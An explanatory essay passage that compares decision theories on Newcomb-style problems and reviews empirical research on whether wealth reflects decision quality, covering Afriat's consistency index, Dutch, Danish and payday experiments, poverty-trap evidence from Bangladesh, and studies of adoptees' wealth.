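Everyone says "up" after heads. After tails, a follower of evidential decision theory says "down", expecting the demon to have foreseen this and to guess correctly, for a payoff of 44. If she said "up", she would expect the demon to have foreseen that too. The demon would then have learned nothing from her answer and would guess at random, for an average of 34. Because her answers differ, the demon always knows how the coin landed, so she gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

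A follower of Gallow's theory says "up" after tails as well, because saying "up" when the demon expects it is worth 12 more than saying "down", whereas saying "down" when the demon expects it is worth only 4 more than saying "up". The demon has to guess at random every time, and the player averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) ÷ 4 = 127.

Weatherson doesn't conclude that Gallow's theory is correct. If the 400 were any positive number below 60, followers of evidential decision theory would win more on average. But the theories disagree only about what to say after tails, and the number is irrelevant to that choice. A test whose result depends on an irrelevant number is a poor way to choose between theories. Weatherson leaves open whether people who evaluate whole policies, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, may still use the test.

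### When a result is evidence

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, argue that "winning" offers very little guidance about which norms of rationality to follow. They often hear that people should choose the decision theory that gets the most utility. But they argue that any precise meaning of "winning" either counts a very wide range of decisions as rational or sets an objective that, without further assumptions, has nothing to do with a person's ultimate goals. A commenter on their post adds that a precise definition of winning already contains a decision theory, so it can't be used to choose one.

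That goes a little too far, because the theories agree about many comparisons. In Wells's simple coin toss, without the predictor and the light, everyone agrees that the people who take the box for free are richer because they choose better. Results are disputed only when how a person decides is connected to circumstances that her act can't change.

In those cases, causal theorists treat riches as evidence of rationality only among people who faced the same circumstances. They have to accept that a perfectly rational person can know in advance that she will end up poorer than people who choose badly. Evidential theorists compare people who had the same evidence. They can keep the taunt against Casey, but they have to explain why Fred's greater riches don't count against their theory, and why Eva is right to pay $2,000 not to see a light. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*,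 thinks one-boxers' riches fail to vindicate evidential decision theory, because its success does not generalise to other problems. Yudkowsky and Soares can count Fred's riches in favour of his choice, but they also have to tell someone to take a box with a bomb in it. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate between LessWrong writers and academic critics as an impasse, with neither side willing to give up its intuitions.

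Anna's million does not count in favor of her choice under any of these theories. She knew about the money before she chose the 2 percent account, so her choice was not evidence that she would inherit, and nobody left her the money because they predicted which account she would choose. The verdict could change if a grandmother had left her the million only because she correctly predicted that Anna would keep it in the 2 percent account. Causal and evidential decision theorists would still tell Anna to switch to the 8 percent fund, since she already has the money and knows it. A functional decision theorist would tell her to stay with the 2 percent account, because a person who would have switched would never have inherited.

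## What experiments show about wealth and the quality of decisions

Outside Newcomb's problem, researchers can investigate whether rich people make better decisions than poor people. They need a measure that doesn't depend on wealth, just as Elo ratings measure chess players' skill separately from the pieces they start with. Economists have such a measure, and they can use it without knowing what people want.

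### Testing choices for consistency

The method relies on revealed preference. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when another was available for the same price, economists infer that she likes the first at least as much. If the other bundle was cheaper, they infer that she likes the first one more, since otherwise she could have bought the cheaper one and spent the difference on something else she wanted. Economists need at least two purchases to test whether she chooses well, because the preferences they infer from one may contradict those they infer from another.

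Suppose a shopper spends $10 on tea and coffee on each of two days, and the prices swap overnight.

| Day | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Packets bought for $10 | Cost of the other day's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 tea, 4 coffee | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 tea, 2 coffee | $8 |

On Monday she could have had Tuesday's bundle for $8, so buying Monday's bundle implies that she prefers it. Her purchase on Tuesday implies the opposite. No single preference ordering fits both choices, so we can tell that something went wrong without knowing her tastes. Whichever bundle she prefers, on at least one day she paid $10 when $8 would have bought her something she liked at least as much.

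Contradictions can also run through a chain of purchases, and the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference rules them all out. If a chain of purchases reveals that a shopper likes A at least as much as B, she must never buy B when A is cheaper. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a person's choices satisfy this axiom exactly when they all maximise a single utility function.

Few people pass perfectly, so Afriat also proposed a measure of how close they come. Under his efficiency index, a purchase reveals a preference over another bundle only if that bundle would have cost at most a fraction *e* of what the shopper spent. The index is the highest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. When *e* is 0.8, the shopper's $10 counts as $8. The other day's bundle also costs $8, so it no longer counts as cheaper, and neither purchase reveals a strict preference. At any higher *e* the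 contradiction remains, so she scores 0.8. Someone whose choices never conflict scores 1.

Suppose a shopper a hundred times richer spends $1,000 each day. She buys 200 packets of tea and 400 of coffee on Monday, and the reverse on Tuesday. The other day's bundle would cost her $800, so her score is still 800 ÷ 1,000, or 0.8. She overpays by $200 instead of $2, but the index depends only on proportions. It therefore avoids the problem of stakes that arose with regret, where Anna's tiny mistake cost more than Ben's large one.

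Wealth doesn't affect the comparison between two shoppers' consistency scores only if both make the same number of comparable choices. Adding purchases to the data can never raise a score, because the old contradictions remain and new ones may appear. A rich household that shops more often could therefore score lower even if it chooses just as carefully.

### What a score of 0.8 means

Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, argues that economists are mistaken when they say, as they often do, that someone who scores 0.8 wastes 20 percent of their income. The tea and coffee shopper did waste 20 percent, since buying each bundle on the other day would have cost her $16 instead of $20. But another shopper might buy 4 packets of tea and 8 of coffee when tea costs $0.50 and coffee costs $1, then 10 packets of tea and no coffee when the prices are reversed.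 She also spends $10 each time and scores 0.8, but buying each bundle on the other day would have cost her only $13, a saving of 35 percent.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret the index more exactly. If someone scores 0.8, then under any sensible utility function, she could have done just as well for about 20 percent less on at least one purchase. Under the utility function that fits her choices best, she could never have saved much more than that on any purchase. The index therefore measures the waste in her worst purchase under that best-fitting function, not her average waste.

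This makes the index a crude way to rank people. Echenique imagines two shoppers who each have two sets of tastes. One follows the same tastes in nine periods out of ten, while the other alternates. The first is surely more consistent, but both score 0.8 at the prices in the example. Polisson and Quah's interpretation clears up the confusion about waste but doesn't change this result.

### The Dutch experiment

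In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues used the index to compare 1,182 adults from an online panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a blue account and a red one by choosing a combination from a line on the screen. One line, for example, offered 20 blue points and 41 red, or 55.4 blue and 17.6 red. The computer then picked one of the two accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, it picked one round at random, and the participant earned 25 euro cents for each point that counted in that round.

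The slope of the line sets the price of blue points in terms of red ones, so the choices work like the purchases of tea and coffee. The computer drew everyone's lines at random from the same range, so a millionaire had no more to spend in the experiment than a student, whereas Anna and Ben started with unequal resources.

The average score was 0.881, compared with 0.659 for 25,000 participants whom Choi and colleagues simulated choosing at random. About 45 percent of the real participants scored above 0.95, a threshold that some economists accept as close enough to perfect consistency, and 23 percent never contradicted themselves. Some groups scored higher than others.

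| Higher-scoring group | Lower-scoring group | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| High income | Low income | 3.3 |
| High education | Low education | 2.6 |
| Men | Women | 2.4 |
| Under 35 | 65 and over | 5.1 |

These differences between group averages are small compared with the 22-point gap between the average participant and a random chooser. Scores also vary a great deal within every group.

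Choi and colleagues then compared household wealth, excluding pensions, with the score of the person most involved in managing the household's money. In their main analysis of 517 households, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 18 percent more wealth, after controlling for income, education, occupation, age and family structure. Other versions gave estimates between 15 and 19 percent.

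Consistent people might be richer because they differ in some other way, so Choi and colleagues also controlled for household income two and four years earlier, attitudes to risk, conscientiousness, and how long people expected to live. None of these changed the result much. The researchers also controlled for scores on a three-question test in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. Each correct answer was associated with about 12 percent more wealth, but the scores explained only a little of the link between consistency and wealth.

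The participants' financial choices suggest how consistency might lead to wealth. People with higher scores kept less of their money in current and savings accounts, which pay little interest. Anna faced the same kind of choice when she kept her money in an account and ignored the fund. People with higher scores were also more likely to own a home, by 4.7 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in score, and Dutch tax law strongly favours homeowners with mortgages.

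So wealth is a very weak indicator of how well people choose when they all have the same options. Consistency, income, education and the other factors in the main analysis together account for only about 18 percent of the variation in wealth, measured on a logarithmic scale. A household a quarter of the way up the wealth distribution had €10,800, while one three quarters of the way up had €242,100. At 18 percent more wealth per standard deviation of consistency, the two households would have to differ by more than fifteen standard deviations for consistency alone to explain that gap. The consistency index stops at 1, so nobody can score much more than one standard deviation above the average.

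The study also doesn't show that consistency causes wealth. Choi and colleagues don't describe controlling for inheritance, so some families may have passed on both money and careful habits. Wealth could also make it easier to choose consistently.

### Consistent but wrong

Choi and colleagues regard consistency as necessary but not sufficient for good decisions. A participant who puts every point into the blue account in every round scores 1 for consistency, because the choices fit a preference for blue points alone. But if a line offers either 50 blue points or 100 red ones, all blue gives an even chance of 50 points or nothing, while all red gives an even chance of 100 points or nothing. Nobody who wants money should choose all blue in that case, however much they like or dislike risk. Only 29 participants almost always chose the same end of the line, but many others made a milder version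 of this mistake and put more points into the more expensive account.

Choi and colleagues devised a stricter test to catch this. They added the mirror image of every choice a participant made, with the two accounts swapped. Since both accounts are equally likely to pay, a sensible participant should be just as happy with the mirrored choice. With the mirrored choices included, the average score falls from 0.881 to 0.733. The tea and coffee shopper's two purchases are mirror images of each other, so if tea and coffee had been the two accounts, Monday's purchase alone would have exposed her mistake.

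The stricter test works because the experimenters know how each account leads to money, but they seldom know as much about real decisions. The index tests whether a person's choices serve some preference ordering, while instrumental rationality requires them to serve the person's own ordering and, on the choice reading, to fit the evidence as well. If Anna chose the 2 percent account every year, she would get a perfect score on the index, because her choices would fit someone who wants that account for its own sake. The woman who mistakes petrol for gin would also get a perfect score if she poured from the same bottle every evening.

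A contradiction doesn't always show a mistake, either. The shopper may have had guests on Tuesday who drink only tea. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that choices can look inconsistent when a person's preferences change between them for reasons the researcher can't observe. Their experiment reduces this problem because participants make all their choices in one session and can win only money.

The stricter score catches more mistakes, but it had no clear link with wealth once Choi and colleagues took the ordinary score into account. They suggest that it is a noisier measure of the same ability. Another possibility is that the extra mistake it catches, misjudging a gamble between two coloured accounts, has little to do with how people manage their savings.

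### How stable the scores are

If the index measures a lasting trait, people should get similar scores each time they take the test. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) checked this in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, using eight datasets covering more than 1,600 people. They calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than error. Values above 0.75 are commonly considered good, and values below 0.5 poor.

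When Nitsch and colleagues divided each Dutch participant's choices into two halves and scored them separately, the reliability was 0.50. In their own experiments, people divided imaginary money between themselves and their best friend. When 97 people took this test twice, about five months apart, the reliability was 0.51. The way the choices appeared on the screen also mattered. When 148 people made the same kind of decision with a diagram, a slider and a list of options, the agreement between the three versions was only about 0.4.

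Nitsch and colleagues think the consistency scores are unreliable mainly because most people score high and differ little from one another, so even small errors can change their ranking. In their data, using a person's first score to predict the second was about twice as inaccurate as assuming that everyone would get the average. Careless slips don't seem to explain the problem, since letting participants revise some of their choices improved neither consistency nor reliability.

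This makes the index unsuitable for judging whether Anna or Ben is more rational. It doesn't refute the Dutch finding about wealth, because random error in a measure usually makes its link with other things look weaker than it is. But if people barely differ in consistency, then consistency is probably a poor explanation for the huge differences in their wealth.

Some members of the Dutch panel had also taken part in an earlier experiment that estimated how often they chose at random instead of following their preferences. Choi and colleagues found that this estimate predicted wealth about as well as their own measure did, with 17 percent more wealth for each standard deviation. Yet the correlation between the two measures was only 0.18. Deciding well may involve several distinct skills, and someone who ranks high on one can rank low on another.

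### Whether lack of money changes how people think

The comparison so far has treated the quality of a person's decisions as separate from their resources. But if being poor makes it harder to think, the same person will make worse decisions with $1,000 than with $1 million, so even a judgment based only on their decisions will partly reflect their wealth.

*Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2013) reports two studies of this. In the first, the researchers asked shoppers at a New Jersey mall to consider a financial problem, such as how to pay for a car repair, and then gave them unrelated tests of spatial skill and reasoning. Thinking about an expensive repair lowered the scores of poorer shoppers but not those of richer ones. The repair was imaginary, so the poorer shoppers had lost no money and had only been reminded of their finances.

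The second study tested the same farmers in Tamil Nadu, India, before the harvest, when they are poor, and after it, when they are relatively rich. They did worse on the tests before the harvest. This design avoids a problem with comparing rich and poor people, who may differ in schooling, health and much else. Mani and colleagues report that free time, nutrition, work effort and stress don't explain the change. They suggest that worrying about money uses up mental capacity that people need for other tasks. Other researchers published a critical technical comment on the paper, and Mani and colleagues replied.

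These tests measure the capacity to think, not whether people choose well among their options. But if the effect carries over to real decisions, someone who judges Ben while he is poor may underestimate how well he would handle Anna's million.

### Before and after payday

In *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making* (2016), Carvalho, Meier and Wang tested whether poverty affects decisions directly by randomly assigning low-income American households to take an online survey shortly before or after payday. Random assignment means the two groups should be alike except for their finances, and the before-payday group did have less cash and lower bank balances.

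People surveyed before payday did as well on cognitive tests as people surveyed after it, and they took similar risks. Carvalho and colleagues also found no difference in the quality of the two groups' decisions. The only difference they report is that the before-payday group behaved as if they were more present-biased about money, meaning that they gave extra weight to getting it immediately.

A simpler explanation for this than faulty reasoning is that they need the money sooner. Suppose a woman has a bill due tomorrow and will owe a $20 late fee if she can't pay it. Someone offers her $50 today or $60 in two weeks. If the $50 lets her pay the bill, it also saves her the $20 fee, so it is worth $70 to her and she should take it. If she gets the same offer a week later, with her wages in the bank, she should wait for the $60, though she is no more patient than before. *Negative Income Shocks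 Increase Discount Rates* makes the same point about families after a drought, who may need food today and so appear impatient even though their underlying preferences haven't changed.

Carvalho and colleagues also asked people to choose when to do tasks that required effort, which tests this explanation. Putting off a tedious task doesn't help anyone pay a bill, so a shortage of cash shouldn't affect the choice, whereas real impatience should. The two groups chose alike. An observer who saw only the choices about money would have judged people to be worse decision-makers before payday, even though they were probably responding sensibly to having fewer options.

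The payday result counts against the idea that being short of cash for a few days makes people choose badly. It may not contradict the study of farmers, because a harvest probably changes a family's finances much more than a payday does. Neither study can show how a lifetime of poverty affects someone's decisions.

### When scarcity makes people more consistent

Lack of money may even improve some decisions. Psychologists have long known that irrelevant details affect how people value things. For example, many people would travel across town to save money on a cheap computer but not to save the same amount on an expensive one. The choices are hard to reconcile, because the saving buys the same groceries in either case. Many people will also pay more for the same product at a fancy hotel than at a run-down store.

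Shah, Shafir and Mullainathan (2015) found in *Scarcity Frames Value* that people with low incomes were less susceptible to such effects. They argue that people who are short of money think about what else it could buy, which is its opportunity cost. A poor shopper who saves $50 on a computer compares the saving with the electricity bill, while a rich one compares it with the computer's price.

A later team repeated the test in a preregistered study of 3,442 people during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Scarcity improves economic valuations when cognitively salient* reports that the whole sample showed the usual effects, but that these tended to be smaller among people with lower incomes. The difference was clearest when scarcity was on people's minds. This supports the original explanation because it suggests that thinking about scarcity matters, as well as having little money.

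Data on real purchases show a similar pattern. In *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, Crawford and Pless (2026) used Afriat's index to measure how consistently 1,664 Danish households chose what to buy. The households scanned the barcodes of everything they bought in 2015, and on average each shopped on about 130 days and bought nearly 490 different products. Household members also answered questions about stress, self-control and how they managed their money. Those who felt stressed or anxious chose more consistently than people in similar financial circumstances who did not. How people felt about their finances mattered as much for consistency as their actual circumstances.

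Crawford and Pless suggest that worry makes people more attentive to prices. They contrast this with a field study by Kaur and colleagues (2025) in which manufacturing workers became more productive when they had fewer financial worries. Both results could be right, because worrying about the rent distracts a worker from the task but gives a shopper good reason to compare prices. The same idea may explain why low-income participants scored slightly lower in the Dutch experiment, since dividing points between coloured accounts has little in common with managing a tight budget.

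The Danish study can't show that worry causes better choices, because careful people might both worry more and shop better. Its headline figure, that households waste almost half of their everyday budget, also deserves caution, partly because of Echenique's objection to reading the index as waste. Another reason is that a household that bought coffee on Monday may not want any on Tuesday, and a researcher who doesn't know what the household has at home may mistake this for inconsistency. Crawford and Pless reply that if the scores were only a product of such detailed data, they would not be related to people's feelings. The reply is somewhat convincing, but anxious households might also keep to more regular shopping lists, which could produce the same relationship.

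These studies do not show that poor people generally choose worse. People with lower incomes chose slightly less consistently in the Dutch experiment but more consistently in the studies of everyday prices, and a few more days until payday made no difference. Knowing that Ben was poor would not be enough to predict whether he would choose better or worse than Anna, because that would also depend on the kind of decision he faced.

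### Cows in Bangladesh

Researchers can also change people's starting resources and watch what happens to them. *Why Do People Stay Poor?* (Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues, 2022) compares two explanations of lasting poverty. One is that poor people differ from others in ability or motivation. The other, which economists call a poverty trap, is that poor people have the same abilities as others but lack the wealth to use them, so their poverty keeps them poor.

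Balboni and colleagues tested which explanation fits better by following 6,000 households in rural Bangladesh that began in extreme poverty. Over the 11-year study, a programme gave randomly selected households a large asset, usually a cow. If poverty came mainly from a lack of ability, the households should have drifted back to their old standard of living whatever they started with. If it came from a trap, a large enough transfer should have let them escape for good.

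The results support the idea of a poverty trap. Households that started above a certain level of assets accumulated more and moved into better occupations, while those that started below it fell back into poverty. Two equally capable households could therefore receive the same help and end up in very different positions because one started with slightly more assets.

Anna's fund, with its $100,000 minimum, is a mild version of such a threshold. If Ben reinvests everything at 6 percent, he will need about 80 years to reach the minimum, even if he makes no mistakes. The poorer households in Bangladesh were worse off than Ben because their assets shrank, so waiting took them further below the threshold.

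Balboni and colleagues also built a model of how people choose their occupations. They estimate that almost all the recipients were initially in the wrong work for their abilities, and that moving them into the right work would bring gains far greater than the cost of the programme. Someone who would do best by raising cattle but can't afford a cow makes no mistake by taking a worse job. The better occupation isn't in her option set, so her regret is zero, even though on the achievement reading she had been steering badly for years.

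Randomly choosing who gets a cow doesn't randomise who starts above the threshold, so the households on either side may have differed in other ways. It is also unclear how widely the result applies. Two members of the team, Ghatak and Heil, say that cities and programmes with a different design are among the cases that still need study. But the experiment shows that, at least in one large group of poor people, a lack of resources can explain a bad result that an observer might blame on a lack of ability.

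### Children who change families

Wealthy families give their children many advantages that are harder to count than a resource such as a cow, and they usually pass on their genes too. Studies of adopted children can separate the effects of these advantages from the effects of genes.

In *Why do wealthy parents have wealthy children?* (2021), Fagereng, Mogstad and Rønning study Korean-born children whom Norwegian parents adopted as infants. The adoption process matched children with families effectively at random, so those who went to rich homes should have been no more talented on average than those who went to poorer ones. The researchers used Norwegian records to measure the adoptees' wealth as adults.

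Adoptees with wealthy adoptive parents were more likely to be well off themselves. Those whose adoptive parents took more financial risk were also more likely to own shares, and they held riskier investments. According to an earlier version of the study, gifts and inheritances were not the main reason for these effects.

This last finding makes the adoptees different from Anna, whose only advantage is inherited money. Wealthy families seem to pass on a way of behaving as well as money. If the adoptees make better investment decisions, they get credit for it on the choice reading, even though they owe the skill to a lucky placement. Roemer would give them none, but someone looking for a good investment adviser has no reason to care how the adviser learned the job. But the adoptees may have learned only to take more risk. Riskier investments usually pay more on average, so people who hold them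 can get richer without choosing any better by their own preferences.

In *Poor Little Rich Kids?* (2020), Black, Devereux and colleagues compare the wealth of a large sample of Swedish adoptees with that of their biological and adoptive parents. The family that raised the adoptees mattered a good deal to their wealth, even before they inherited anything, and everything that happened before birth mattered much less. In a 2015 version of the paper, Black and colleagues conclude that greater talent is not the main reason children from wealthier families become wealthy, and that even in relatively egalitarian Sweden "wealth begets wealth".

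Biology matters more for how far people get in school than for how rich they become, according to a summary of the research in Microeconomic Insights. A person's wealth is therefore probably a worse guide to inborn ability than their education is, though neither measures how well they make decisions.

The adoptee studies also show why we can't isolate someone's own contribution by subtracting an inheritance from their bank balance. The subtraction works for Anna and Ben because there are no other differences between them in the example. Two real people with equal inheritances, or none, may still have grown up with very different resources, and the effects can last long after they leave home.
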